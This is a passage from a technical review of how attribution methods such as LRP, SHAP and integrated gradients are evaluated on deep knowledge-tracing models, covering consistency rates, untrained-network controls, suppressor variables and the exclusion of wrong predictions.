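The equivalent control for knowledge tracing is to compute the consistency rate for untrained networks with the same design. A useful template is *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather models and makes pairwise comparisons between a trained model's attributions, a randomised model's attributions and the raw input, using five sets of random weights. In knowledge tracing, the consistency rate compares the trained network's attributions with the input marks, but the same comparison for an untrained network is missing.

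| Explanation | Rate, trained network | Rate, untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Random signs | 50% | 50% |
| Always positive | share of right answers | share of right answers |
| Copied marks | 100% | 100% |
| Signs that depend on learned weights | high, if training produced the expected effects | about 50% on average |

Only the last explanation has different rates in the two columns. The control also avoids the problem with noise, because random signs get the same poor rate both times.

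In an untrained network, about 50% of signs should be as expected, because the one-slot code gives right and wrong answers on a skill separate random weights, so nothing favours the expected signs. But far more than 0.09% of sequences could pass, because inputs can repeat. If a student answers 14 questions on one skill, with several right and several wrong, the record contains only two different inputs. If each input keeps one random sign throughout, both signs are as expected in a quarter of untrained networks. If all 14 answers are right, the record passes in half of them. Many ASSISTments problem sets cover a single skill, so such records could be common.

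Other codings can produce larger swings. If a network receives marks as 1 and −1 and multiplies them all by one random weight, every sign matches the expected one when the weight is positive, and none does when it is negative. The average over many networks is still 50%, but a single untrained network could score 100% by luck. The control therefore needs many sets of random weights, and it should include average rates as well as the share of passing sequences. It also needs to use the same sequences for every network, because Lu and colleagues kept only sequences with correct forecasts, and an untrained network would select different ones.

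A simpler change, whose result can be worked out without an experiment, is to multiply the network's output weights and output bias by −1. This reverses the sign of the logit, so every answer that raised the predicted chance of success now lowers it. If LRP starts from the logit, all its scores change sign, and a consistency rate of 92% becomes 8%. An explanation that copied the marks would still score 100%, so LRP can't be copying the marks when it starts from the logit. If LRP started from the probability, its signs would stay the same even though the answers' effects had reversed.

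Testing partly trained networks could show which layers the rate depends on. In *On the Interpretability of Deep Learning Based Models for Knowledge Tracing*, Ding and Larson (2021) trained only the output layer of a DKT model and left the recurrent layer's weights random.

| Data | AUC, fully trained | AUC, random recurrent layer |
|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2009–10, version (a) | 0.81 | 0.79 |
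| ASSISTments 2009–10, version (b) | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| ASSISTments 2009–10, version (c) | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| EdNet | 0.70 | 0.67 |

Ding and Larson conclude that most of the performance comes from mapping the record into a large space, where a simple output layer can separate students who will succeed from those who won't. Training the recurrent layer adds only 0.02 or 0.03 to the AUC.

A high consistency rate for this network would show that the expected signs don't require a trained memory. It wouldn't be a failure of LRP, because the trained output weights can make right answers raise the predicted chance of success. A researcher could also compute the rate at several points during training to see whether it rises from 50% as predictions improve. Another option is to train a network on shuffled outcomes, as Adebayo and colleagues did with image labels. In knowledge tracing, the researcher should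 shuffle only the answers the network has to predict, so that the input records stay the same.

None of the three papers that publish consistency rates reports one for an untrained or partly trained network. Ding and Larson measured how well their partly trained network predicts, not the signs of its attributions.

### Does agreement show only plausibility?

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) agree with Jacovi and Goldberg that an explanation's match with human judgement is evidence only that it is plausible. For example, a network might detect cancer from a timestamp that one hospital adds to its X-rays. A doctor would prefer an explanation that highlights the tumour, even though it would be false.

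Their experiment shows how much an attribution method can miss when the network's reasons are known. They took photographs of two similar bird species, assigned the labels at random, and altered the pictures that received one of the labels, for instance by adding a watermark. Since the birds no longer predicted the label, a network could succeed only by using the alteration. About 70% of the 100 networks were more than 95% accurate, but none of the five attribution methods consistently gave the altered area nearly all the credit. SHAP did best, giving the altered area an average of 69% of the credit when that area covered 40% of the picture.

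Basu and Chakraborty tested directly whether plausibility and faithfulness are related. For three language models, they compared each explanation's win rate with its overlap with the words people had marked as important. The correlations were all below 0.04 in absolute value. With about 400 examples per model, they could have missed a weak correlation but probably not one above 0.14.

The consistency test is open to the same objection, but LRP doesn't use the expected signs. It receives the marks as part of the input, not as targets for its scores, and its rules treat the slots for right and wrong answers identically. If right answers get positive scores and wrong answers get negative ones, the difference has to come from the network's weights. Agreement is therefore some evidence about the network and the method together.

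A simple calculation shows how much. For a fixed reference input, let $m$ be the share of answers that affect the network's output in the expected direction, and let $s$ be the share for which the method reports the direction correctly. An answer is consistent if both are as they should be, or if two errors cancel out. If the method's errors are independent of the network's departures from expectation, the rate is

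$$C = ms + (1-m)(1-s)$$

A rate of 92% could mean that $m$ is 100% and $s$ is 92%, or the reverse, or that both are about 96%. Under independence, both shares must be at least 92% or both at most 8%. In the second case, the network has learned the opposite of what people expect and the method reverses nearly every sign.

Copied marks violate the independence assumption. If 70% of answers have the expected effect, copying gives the correct direction for exactly those 70%, so $m$ and $s$ are both 0.7. The formula gives 58%, but the actual rate is 100%, because the method is wrong on the same answers where the network departs from expectation. The untrained control would help check the assumption, since a method biased toward the expected signs would score above 50% on average even with random weights.

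Some evidence about $m$ doesn't depend on LRP. Ding and Larson plotted how a DKT model's predictions for all skills changed after each answer, for one student from ASSISTments and one from EdNet. Most predictions rose after a right answer and fell after a wrong one, with occasional exceptions. This makes it more believable that a high consistency rate reflects the network's behaviour, although two students are a small sample.

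The same study suggests a network can have the expected signs without tracking separate skills. Ding and Larson simulated a student who answered every question correctly on one of three randomly chosen skills. After 20 answers, the network predicted success on most other skills too, whichever skill the student had practised. They think DKT mainly learns a student's general ability. Such a network would score well on the consistency test because right answers raise its predictions, but its explanations would do little to help a teacher find out which skill a student lacks.

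## Can a faithful explanation score low?

The consistency test assumes that every right answer raises the network's predicted chance of success and every wrong answer lowers it. If a wrong answer raises the prediction, a faithful explanation gives it a positive attribution, and the test counts this as inconsistent. A negative attribution would pass the test but misrepresent the network. The share of answers that have the expected effect therefore determines how high a faithful explanation can score.

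### Predictions that move the wrong way

Yeung and Yeung (2018), in *Addressing Two Problems in Deep Knowledge Tracing via Prediction-Consistent Regularization*, noticed unexpected effects while trying to reproduce the original deep knowledge tracing (DKT) results on ASSISTments data. They plotted the model's predictions for one student after each answer. At the sixth step, the student answered a whole-number subtraction question incorrectly, and the predicted chance of success on that skill went up. Later, a wrong answer on ordering decimals raised the prediction for that skill considerably. Yeung and Yeung call this the reconstruction problem because the network's output fails to reproduce the answer it has just received.

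They attribute this to the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. It compares the student's next answer only with the network's prediction for that question. If many students get a question on decimals wrong and then one on fractions wrong, the network learns to lower its prediction for fractions after a wrong answer on decimals. It learns little about how to change its prediction for decimals, because the next question is rarely on decimals.

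Yeung and Yeung counted consecutive answers to test whether decimals are a prerequisite for fractions. If they were, one could defend the network by arguing that failure on decimals mainly predicts failure on fractions. After a wrong answer on decimals, students got the next question on fractions wrong in 367 of 448 cases (82%). After a wrong answer on fractions, they got the next question on decimals wrong in 361 of 451 cases (80%). The dependence runs both ways, which suggests that students learn the two skills together. However, the counts don't include decimals followed by decimals, which would test the prediction in question most directly.

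To measure the problem, let $\Delta_t$ be the change in the prediction for the skill of answer $t$, from just before that answer to just after it. With $2a_t-1$ as the expected sign, the two measures are averages over all answers:

$$m_1 = \text{mean}\big[(2a_t-1)\,\mathrm{sign}(\Delta_t)\big], \qquad m_2 = \text{mean}\big[(2a_t-1)\,\Delta_t\big]$$

$m_1$ is 1 if every prediction moves in the expected direction and 0 if half do. As long as every prediction changes at least slightly, the share that moves as expected is $(1+m_1)/2$. The second measure also accounts for the size of the changes.

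Yeung and Yeung then added three terms to the loss. One penalises the network for failing to reproduce the answer it has just received, and the other two penalise large changes in its predictions from one step to the next. The table shows results before and after this change.

| Data | $m_1$ | Share moving as expected | $m_2$ | AUC, next answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2009 | 0.30 → 0.45 | 65% → 72% | 0.016 → 0.057 | 0.821 → 0.823 |
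| ASSISTments 2015 | 0.62 → 0.81 | 81% → 91% | 0.048 → 0.059 | 0.737 → 0.737 |
| ASSISTments Challenge | 0.12 → 0.31 | 56% → 65% | −0.006 → 0.044 | 0.734 → 0.729 |
| Statics 2011 | −0.26 → 0.48 | 37% → 74% | −0.066 → 0.032 | 0.816 → 0.835 |
| Simulated students | −0.15 → 0.91 | 42% → 95% | −0.013 → 0.166 | 0.826 → 0.826 |

On two of the five datasets, the original network's predictions moved in the wrong direction more than half the time. On the Challenge data, slightly more than half of the changes were in the expected direction, but those in the wrong direction were larger on average, so $m_2$ was negative. The added terms corrected many of these movements with little or no loss of accuracy, so the original networks didn't need them to predict well.

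A low $m_1$ doesn't necessarily imply a low consistency rate, because $m_1$ is based on the prediction for the skill the student has just practised, while the consistency test explains the prediction for the next question. The simulated students, for example, all answer the same 50 exercises in the same order, and their abilities are fixed, so a right answer is always evidence of higher ability. If the network had a separate output for each exercise, which Yeung and Yeung don't specify, training would never have used the output for an exercise the student had just completed. That output could drift in either direction, but the consistency test would never use it.

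### Newer measurements

More recent networks show similar behaviour. In *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*, Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025) followed predictions over consecutive attempts at the same skill and calculated the share of changes that went against the student's answer. Random changes would give about 50%. A DKT model trained on ASSISTments data had a rate of 41%, compared with the 35% implied by Yeung and Yeung's $m_1$ for their 2009 data. Llama 3 8B, a general-purpose language model, had a rate of 50% before training on student records and 45% after.

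*Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing* reports rates of 44% to 46% for an ordinary DKT model on mathematics exercises from Estonian schools, depending on the length of the records. A version with built-in rules had rates of 36% to 41%. Its rules signal mastery after two right answers in a row and lack of mastery after three wrong ones.

These figures are harder to interpret. The definition compares each change with the "subsequent response", so it may measure whether the forecast moved towards an answer the network had not yet received. The model also predicts results for individual quizzes rather than whole skills, so its forecast can fall after a right answer because the next quiz is harder.

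The problem also occurs outside DKT. *Deep-IRT* (2019) used a different kind of network and found some counterintuitive predictions for one student's first 50 answers.

### Training networks to follow the expected direction

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency and Monotonicity Regularization for Neural Knowledge Tracing*, build the test's assumption into training. They insert right answers to randomly chosen questions into a student's record and compare the predictions for the original questions before and after. If $p$ is the original prediction and $p'$ the new one, the penalty is the average of

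$$\max(0,\; p - p')$$

so the network pays only when an extra right answer lowers a prediction. Similar penalties apply when extra wrong answers raise a prediction, when removing right answers raises one, and when removing wrong answers lowers one.

Inserting right answers into one student's record lowered several of the ordinary DKT model's predictions but raised those of the model trained with the penalty. Lee and colleagues don't report how often this happened across all students, but they report the effect on accuracy. To check that the direction matters, they also trained networks with reversed penalties, which reward the unexpected direction. The table shows the AUC of DKT models with penalties based on removing right answers.

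| Data | No penalty | Expected direction | Reversed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2015 | 0.720 | 0.724 | 0.665 |
| ASSISTments Challenge | 0.744 | 0.756 | 0.747 |
| Statics 2011 | 0.864 | 0.871 | 0.868 |
| EdNet | 0.728 | 0.740 | 0.712 |

The expected direction did better than the reversed one in all 16 comparisons (four penalties on four datasets). But on the Challenge data, three of the four reversed penalties also improved on the model without a penalty, so some of the benefit there must come from training on altered records rather than from the direction. The largest gain Lee and colleagues report, an increase in AUC from 0.744 to 0.791 on the same data, comes mostly from a third technique, which replaces questions with similar ones and doesn't involve direction. Inserting and removing answers raised the AUC only to 0.760.

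These results suggest that the test's assumption is a good rule on average. Lee and colleagues also found that students who answered a question correctly tended to have answered a higher share of earlier questions correctly. When an ordinary network breaks the rule, it has therefore often learned something unhelpful, which a researcher would want an explanation to show. A faithful explanation shows this by giving the "wrong" sign, and the consistency test gives it a lower score as a result.

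Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Monotonic Knowledge Tracing for Assessing Students' Dynamic Mastery of Knowledge Concepts*, use a weaker version of the rule. During training, they flip the student's latest answer and require the estimated mastery of the skills involved to be at least as high after a right answer as after a wrong one. A right answer doesn't have to raise the estimate above its previous level. On the two datasets where each question tests one skill, their estimates were better than those of eight other models at separating students who got a question right from those who got it wrong.

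### Why a good model may break the rule

The difference between the two versions of the rule matters because students learn from their mistakes. Bayesian knowledge tracing makes this explicit. As *Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model* (2024) sets out, it first updates the probability of mastery, $P(L)$, after a right answer:

$$P(L \mid \text{right}) = \frac{P(L)(1-S)}{P(L)(1-S) + (1-P(L))G}$$

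where $S$ is the probability of a slip and $G$ the probability of a lucky guess. A right answer raises the estimate whenever $G + S$ is below 1. The model then adds the probability that the student learned the skill from the question.

Suppose a student has a 20% chance of mastery, a slip probability of 0.1, a guess probability of 0.2 and a learning probability of 0.3. A wrong answer first lowers the chance of mastery to 3%, but learning then raises it to 32%. The predicted chance of answering the next question correctly rises from 34% to 42%. After a right answer, it would have risen to 67%. The wrong answer raises the prediction compared with no answer but lowers it compared with a right answer, so the sign of a faithful attribution depends on the reference input.

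Difficulty can have a similar effect. Bayesian knowledge tracing treats all questions on a skill as equally hard, but newer systems often don't. *MERIT* (2026), which uses a language model to predict answers, gives the example of a student who got five of the easiest questions right in a row, but whose forecast for a harder question is only 0.35. The forecast might have been even lower without those five answers, so its low value doesn't show that they lowered it.

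Right answers on easy questions can lower a network's forecast if tutoring software gives these questions mainly to weaker students. Suppose half of the students are strong and have an 80% chance of getting the next, hard question right, while the others have a 30% chance. Without any record of a student's earlier answers, the best forecast is 55%. The software gives an easy question to 20% of strong students, who get it right 95% of the time, and to 80% of weak students, who get it right 85% of the time. A student who answers it correctly then has only a 22% probability of being strong, and the forecast falls to 41%, because being given the easy question is stronger evidence about ability than getting it right.

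Some answers should have almost no effect because they concern unrelated skills. Yeung and Yeung think a network should ideally change only the predictions related to the latest answer, but their DKT model tended to move the predictions for most skills together. If a third of the answers in a record had no effect and the rest had the expected effect, a faithful explanation would score 67%, because the strict definition counts zeros as inconsistent. If the irrelevant answers instead had tiny effects in random directions, its score would average 83%.

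### Inputs that correct for other inputs

A suppressor variable is an input that has no statistical relationship with the outcome but still improves the prediction by correcting another input. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example, building on Haufe and colleagues (2014). The first input is the signal plus a disturbance, $x_1 = z + \eta$, and the second is the disturbance alone, $x_2 = \eta$. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. The second input gets a large negative weight even though it contains no information about $z$ by itself.

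The same thing can happen with students' marks. Suppose that a student first answers a reading question and then a word problem that requires both reading and subtraction. The next question is plain subtraction. Half of the students can read well enough, half can subtract, the two abilities are independent, and nobody guesses or slips. With marks of 1 and 0, the best forecast is

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2} + x_{\text{word}} - \tfrac{1}{2}x_{\text{reading}}$$

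This linear formula gives the exact probability for every record that can occur. The attributions below use the average marks as the reference input, so each is the weight times the difference between the student's mark and the average.

| Reading | Word problem | Forecast for subtraction | Attribution, reading | Attribution, word problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 100% | −0.25 | 0.75 |
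| right | wrong | 0% | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| wrong | wrong | 50% | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Students have a 50% chance of getting the subtraction question right whether or not they got the reading question right. But a student who can read and still failed the word problem can't subtract, whereas one who failed it and can't read might be able to. Among students who failed the word problem, a right answer on reading therefore lowers the forecast for subtraction.

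The word problem always has the expected sign and the reading question never does, so a faithful explanation of the best possible model scores 50% for every student. Leaving out the reading question would raise the score to 100%, but it would also raise the mean squared error of the forecasts from 0.125 to 0.167.

Wilming and colleagues also derive the weights for two inputs with correlated noise. If the noise has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, and only the first input contains the signal, the ratio of the best weights is

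$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

The second input's sign depends on the noise correlation, not on any relationship with the outcome. The same calculation shows that an input can have a negative weight even if it is positively related to the outcome. Suppose the second input contains the signal at 30% of its strength in the first, both standard deviations are 1, and the noise correlation is 0.6. The best weights are then in the ratio 0.82 to −0.30. In a student's record, the second input would be an answer that predicts success on its own but lowers the forecast once the network accounts for the other answers.

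Researchers disagree about how an explanation should treat such inputs. Wilming and colleagues propose that an input can be important only if it is statistically related to the outcome. By that standard, any attribution to the reading question is an error. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that LRP, SHAP and several other methods make this error in simulations. But if an explanation is meant to describe the network, a negative score for the reading question is correct, because the network subtracts it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes that suppressor variables often don't match what experts expect, which is also why they lower the consistency rate.

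It isn't known how common suppressor variables are in real student records. *Scrutinizing XAI* describes their practical effect as hard to estimate and likely to differ between fields. Marks on different skills usually rise and fall together because some students are stronger overall, which favours positive effects for right answers. Questions that test several skills at once, like the word problem, are a likely source of exceptions.

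### Four combinations of network and explanation

The table shows the rate for each combination of network, which may or may not follow the expected direction, and explanation, which may or may not be faithful. In the last column, a network that doesn't follow the expected direction departs from it for 30% of answers, and an unfaithful explanation reports the wrong sign for a random 30%.

| Network | Explanation | Expected rate | Example |
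|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | Faithful | 100% | 100% |
| Follows the rule | Unfaithful | Share of signs reported correctly | 70% |
| Breaks the rule for some answers | Faithful | Share of answers with the expected effect | 70% |
| Breaks the rule for some answers | Unfaithful | Anything from 0% to 100% | 58% |

A rate of 70% could therefore come from an accurate explanation of an unusual network or a poor explanation of an ordinary one. The rate alone can't show which, because it is calculated only from the marks and the attributions.

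If the network breaks the rule and the explanation is also unfaithful, the rate depends on which signs are wrong, as it did for copied marks. This makes the test unreliable even for comparing explanation methods on a single network. In the reading example, a method that reversed the sign of the reading question would score 100%, while a faithful method would score 50%.

The networks that Yeung and Yeung or Lee and colleagues trained to follow the rule could also get higher rates than ordinary DKT models, even if researchers used the same explanation method on both. The improvement would come from the networks, but a researcher who saw only the rates might credit the method.

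A faithful explanation would have a consistency rate equal to $m$, the share of answers that have the expected effect on the network's output. Finding $m$ requires changing the answers in a record and observing the output. If an explanation's consistency rate is $C$, it must have the wrong sign for at least $|C - m|$ of the answers. For example, a rate of 92% for a network with $m = 65\%$ would mean that at least 27% of the signs are wrong.

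The results for ASSISTments make this measurement worthwhile. In the 2021 test by Lu and colleagues, nearly 80% of sequences had at least 13 consistent answers out of 14, so the average rate was about 74% or higher. Yeung and Yeung's network moved its predictions in the expected direction for only 65% of answers in data from the same school year. The two figures are not directly comparable, because they concern different networks and different outputs, and Lu and colleagues kept only sequences with correct forecasts. If they did describe the same quantity, at least 9% of LRP's signs would be wrong. Computing $m_1$ only where the next question was on the same skill would make the comparison fairer, because training does use the prediction for that skill in those cases.

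## Do the signs show whether the model's own prediction was right?

Some descriptions of the consistency test can be misread as saying that positive attributions should go with correct predictions and negative ones with wrong predictions. If a researcher compares the sum of the attribution scores with correctness in this way, the result follows from arithmetic, regardless of the explanation's quality. Prediction correctness still affects which records enter the consistency test, and recent studies use attribution patterns to detect a model's errors.

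### What the scores must add up to

The scores of integrated gradients and exact Shapley values, as described earlier, add up to the model's output minus its output for the reference input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call this property completeness. For a knowledge-tracing network with logit $z$, record $x$ and reference $x'$,

$$\sum_t R_t = z(x) - z(x')$$

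If the reference is neutral, with a logit of zero and so a predicted probability of one half, the attributions add up to the network's logit for the input. Their total is therefore positive when the network predicts success and negative when it predicts failure.

Let $y$ be 1 if the student gets the next question right and 0 otherwise. Multiplying each score by $2y-1$ turns it into an attribution toward the actual outcome. The scores then add up to $(2y-1)z$, which is positive exactly when the prediction was right. A complete method with a neutral reference therefore gets a perfect result on this comparison, whatever its individual scores are.

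For example, suppose the logit is 1, which means a 73% chance of success. One explanation gives two past answers scores of +3 and −2, and another gives them −2 and +3. Both total 1, so both favour the actual outcome if the student succeeds and oppose it if the student fails. But the two explanations give each answer opposite signs. If the student got the first question right and the second wrong, the first explanation has a consistency rate of 100% and the second has a rate of 0%. Even random scores would pass the comparison if the last one were chosen to produce the required total.

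A researcher could also measure the total attribution toward success, as the knowledge-tracing papers do, or toward whichever outcome the network predicts. The table shows how often the sign of the total would match the correctness of Wang and colleagues' EdNet predictions, assuming a complete method with a neutral reference.

| Total measured toward | Positive when | Match with prediction correctness |
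|---|---|---|
| Success | the network predicts success | 66% |
| The predicted outcome | always | 67% |
| The actual outcome | the prediction is right | 100% |

The 66% is the share of students who got the last question right. A student got it right if the total was positive and the forecast correct, or if the total was negative and the forecast wrong. The 67% is the network's accuracy. None of the three figures depends on how the method divides the total among the answers.

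Established methods can divide the same total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a reference of zero for both, integrated gradients gives the first input a score of 1 and the second 0, while Shapley values give each ½. Both methods are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between them "somewhat subjective".

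If the reference isn't neutral, the sign of the total may not match the outcome the network predicts. Suppose the reference is an average record with a forecast of 70%, and the student's own record gives 60%. The scores total −0.44 in log-odds, although the network still predicts success. The negative total shows only that the student's forecast is lower than the forecast for the average record.

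Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference with an output near zero, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) uses the same convention. This suits an image classifier with many classes, because a black picture provides little evidence for any of them. But if the output is the probability of a right answer, a value near zero means the model confidently predicts a wrong one. Nearly every total measured from that reference would then be positive.

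LRP as Lu and colleagues use it isn't complete because it leaves out the biases. In the earlier two-answer example with an output bias of −1.5, the scores add up to about 0.70, but the logit is −0.80.

Counting individual signs doesn't make the comparison more informative. Twelve scores of −0.1 and two of 1.5 total 1.8, so the network predicts success even though most signs are negative. If a record has 12 right and 2 wrong answers, all with the expected signs, 86% of the signs are positive. That means 86% match the outcome if the student succeeds and 14% if the student fails, although the explanation is the same.

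### Explaining a wrong prediction

A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction shows what led the model to it. In knowledge tracing, that explanation may contain nothing unusual, because even well-calibrated forecasts of 75% are followed by a wrong answer about one time in four. When that happens, the student's earlier right answers can still have positive scores and the earlier wrong answers negative ones, which gives a consistency rate of 100%.

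In other cases, the model relied on something it shouldn't have. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies SHAP to a classifier of toxic comments. For some harmless comments that the classifier labelled toxic, SHAP highlighted single words, such as swear words or political jargon. *Beyond Accuracy* counts this as a serious weakness of SHAP. But if those words did cause the mistake, SHAP correctly highlighted them, and the weakness is in the classifier.

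*Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) interprets similar evidence the other way. The study used SHAP scores to identify the flawed reasoning of a spam filter that had accepted a professional-looking spam newsletter. Both interpretations depend on whether the model responded to the highlighted words. Sundararajan and colleagues judged attribution methods by mathematical properties such as completeness because they found no experiment that could distinguish errors in the model from errors in the attribution method.

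Studies of image classifiers must also decide which class to explain when the prediction is wrong. In *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, Cai (2025) argues for the predicted class, because explaining the true one mixes the model's accuracy into the evaluation of the explanation. In Cai's example, a network mistakes a tiger shark for a hammerhead. The explanation of "hammerhead" highlights the shark's tail, which suggests the network confused the tails of the two species. The network classifies about 70% of the test images correctly, so explaining the true class would mean explaining a label it didn't choose for the other 30%.

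The choice of which class to explain can also affect how well a method scores. *PhaseWin* (2026), which searches for the image regions that most influence a classifier, describes explaining a wrongly predicted class as easier than explaining the true one, since the predicted class already has the strongest response. The choice matters less when there are only two outcomes, as in knowledge tracing, because explaining failure instead of success reverses every sign but adds no information.

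### Leaving out the wrong predictions

Lu and colleagues don't say why they left out the sequences with wrong forecasts, which made up 30% of their 2020 test. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* similarly leaves out false predictions, to avoid noise from them. It checks each explanation against the object that a question about a picture refers to, and a network that answers wrongly may have relied on a different object. The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, so this selection removed very few of them.

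That reasoning doesn't carry over to the consistency test, because the student's next answer affects neither the scores nor the expected signs. The selection can therefore change the average rate only by changing the mix of records. It favours confident forecasts, because these are more often right, and the CLEVR-XAI study suggests that this could raise the rate. In that study, keeping only correct answers with a predicted probability above 0.99999 raised the average share of LRP's relevance on the right object from 0.85 to 0.90. The method was the same, so the score partly reflected the network's confidence.

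Suppose half of all sequences have confident forecasts, which are right 90% of the time, and an average consistency rate of 95%. The other half have uncertain forecasts, which are right 55% of the time, and an average rate of 80%. The average rate is 87.5% for all sequences, 89.3% for those with correct forecasts, and 82.7% for those with wrong ones. Including only correct forecasts raises the published figure by about two points, and the correct and wrong groups differ by almost seven, even though the outcome didn't affect any sequence's score.

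The selection may also hide cases where the network broke the expected rule. If a wrong answer raised a forecast for no good reason, the forecast is more likely to be wrong, and the record is more likely to drop out. This bias probably raises the rate in most cases but could also lower it. A network that correctly uses one answer to adjust for another, as in the earlier example of reading and word problems, can predict better by departing from the expected signs.

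Including the missing sequences could change published results substantially. In the 2021 test on ASSISTments, nearly 80% of the 4,972 correctly predicted sequences had a rate of 90% or above. If nothing is assumed about the 2,171 missing sequences, the share for all sequences could be anywhere from about 56% to 86%. The true figure is unlikely to be near either limit, because the same kinds of records occur in both groups.

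None of the three papers that publish consistency rates compares them between correctly and wrongly predicted sequences. Wang and colleagues calculated relevance for every sequence in their EdNet test, so they had the scores to make this comparison, but they report rates only for positive and negative predictions. They describe the test as similar to the 2020 one, which implies that they left out the wrong predictions, though they don't say so directly. Their deletion tests did include wrongly predicted sequences, as did those of Lu and colleagues.

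A direct comparison of right and wrong forecasts would be hard to interpret, because a lower rate of expected signs among the wrong ones could come from the mix of records. A better test would compare sequences with similar forecasts, such as 70% to 75%, and check whether the rate is lower when the student then fails. If it is, unexpected signs may mark records where the network's reasoning is unreliable. If the rates are the same, the signs provide no warning beyond the forecast itself. Neither result would show whether the signs are faithful.

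### Using attributions to detect errors

Several recent studies use attribution patterns to warn that a language model's answer may be wrong. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, study questions with two candidate answers. One asks which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, was associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with the All-Stars. The model chooses Clapton, although he was associated with the All-Stars, possibly because the record label is more strongly linked to him in the training data.

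Tong and colleagues measure a keyword's effect by replacing its internal representation with an average one and observing how the model's preference between the two answers changes. They then remove an influential keyword and repeat the measurement for the others. Removing a misleading keyword often switches the model from the wrong answer to the correct one, while removing the decisive keyword behind a correct answer tends to leave the model undecided. A classifier learns from these changes to predict whether the original answer was correct.

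For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier had an AUC of 0.91 on questions about scientists for which the model demonstrably knew the facts. The AUC was 0.79 on all the questions about scientists, 0.95 on the general-knowledge test TriviaQA and 0.75 on the mathematics problems of GSM8K. A classifier trained only on questions about scientists also had an AUC of 0.93 on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings.

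The detector measures effects toward the answer the model chose, so it doesn't require the correct one. The size of the effects wasn't enough to identify errors. In a related analysis, masking a keyword changed the model's preference by an average of 0.45 for wrong answers and 0.50 for right ones. Keywords had effects with opposite signs in 19.3% of pairs for wrong answers and 13.7% for right ones. The difference in signs is real but too small to classify an individual answer, and Tong and colleagues use the joint pattern of effects instead.

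In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) look for errors in individual steps of a model's written reasoning. They replace parts of Llama 3.1 8B with components that are easier to interpret, then trace which internal features influenced each step. This produces an attribution graph, a network of weighted connections from the input to the output. A classifier uses summary statistics of the graph, such as the number of active features and the strength of their influence, to predict whether the step is correct. The table compares the classifier's AUC with that of the best alternative method, and with those of versions trained on only one of the other tasks.

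| Task | Best alternative | Trained on this task | Trained on another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.55–0.70 |
| Boolean logic | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.46–0.62 |
| GSM8K | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.44–0.57 |

The patterns contain information about errors, but they differ between tasks, and some classifiers did worse than chance when transferred to another task. Even on arithmetic, catching 95% of the wrong steps meant also flagging 37% of the correct ones. The statistics include the model's confidence in its output, which is informative by itself, but removing the group that contains it lowered the AUC on arithmetic only from 0.92 to 0.90, so most of the signal came from the other statistics.

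Other studies use related measurements. *Grad Detect* (2026) predicts a language model's errors from the gradients in each of its layers, and beats methods based on confidence by 3 to 8 percentage points. *CodeCircuit* (2026) applies attribution graphs to individual lines of model-written code.

Success at detecting errors doesn't show that the attributions are faithful, because a classifier needs only a pattern that differs between right and wrong answers. If a method reversed the sign of every score, a classifier trained on the reversed scores could detect errors just as well, although every sign would be wrong.

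Zhao and colleagues tested one of their explanations by changing the model. When asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 14 by 7 too early. In the graph, they found a highly active feature associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero, the model added 7 to 14 and reached the correct result, 147. This supports the claim that the feature contributed to the error, which the classifier's AUC alone couldn't do.

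An explanation can be faithful and still not help detect errors. In knowledge tracing, for example, a student's record doesn't determine whether the student will slip on the next question. To test whether attributions help, a researcher could train one classifier on the forecast alone and another on the forecast plus the attributions, then compare how well they identify wrong forecasts for new students. If the second did no better, the explanations could still be faithful, because the remaining errors might depend on things the record doesn't contain.

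## Which tests check the sign against the model itself?

To check whether an answer raised or lowered a prediction, a researcher can change that answer and run the network again. If the answer has a positive score and the predicted chance of success falls without it, the sign describes the network correctly, whatever mark the student got. Several tests work this way, but most depend more on the sizes of the scores than on their signs.

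### Deleting answers in order of relevance

Lu and colleagues ran a deletion test alongside the consistency rate in 2020. If the network predicts success, such tests first delete the answer with the highest relevance, because removing it should lower the predicted chance of success the most. If the network predicts failure, they first delete the answer with the most negative relevance, because removing it should raise that chance the most.

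On correctly predicted sequences, accuracy starts at 100% and falls when deletions push the predicted probability across 0.5. On wrongly predicted sequences, it starts at 0% and rises, because reversing a wrong forecast makes it right. Both curves therefore measure how often deletions reverse a forecast, so a researcher could pool all the sequences and report the share of reversals without using the students' next answers.

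Wang and colleagues (2023) applied the test to gradient × input scores for five kinds of knowledge-tracing network. Removing five of the 14 answers cut the accuracy of DKT from 100% to about 57%, while removing five random answers cut it only to about 95%. For the other four networks, accuracy fell to between 65% and 71%. Negative predictions made up only 8,777 of 35,035 sequences in one dataset and 10,865 of 71,187 in the other, too few to account for all the reversals in DKT, so removing the answers with the highest scores must have reversed at least 24% of the predictions of success.

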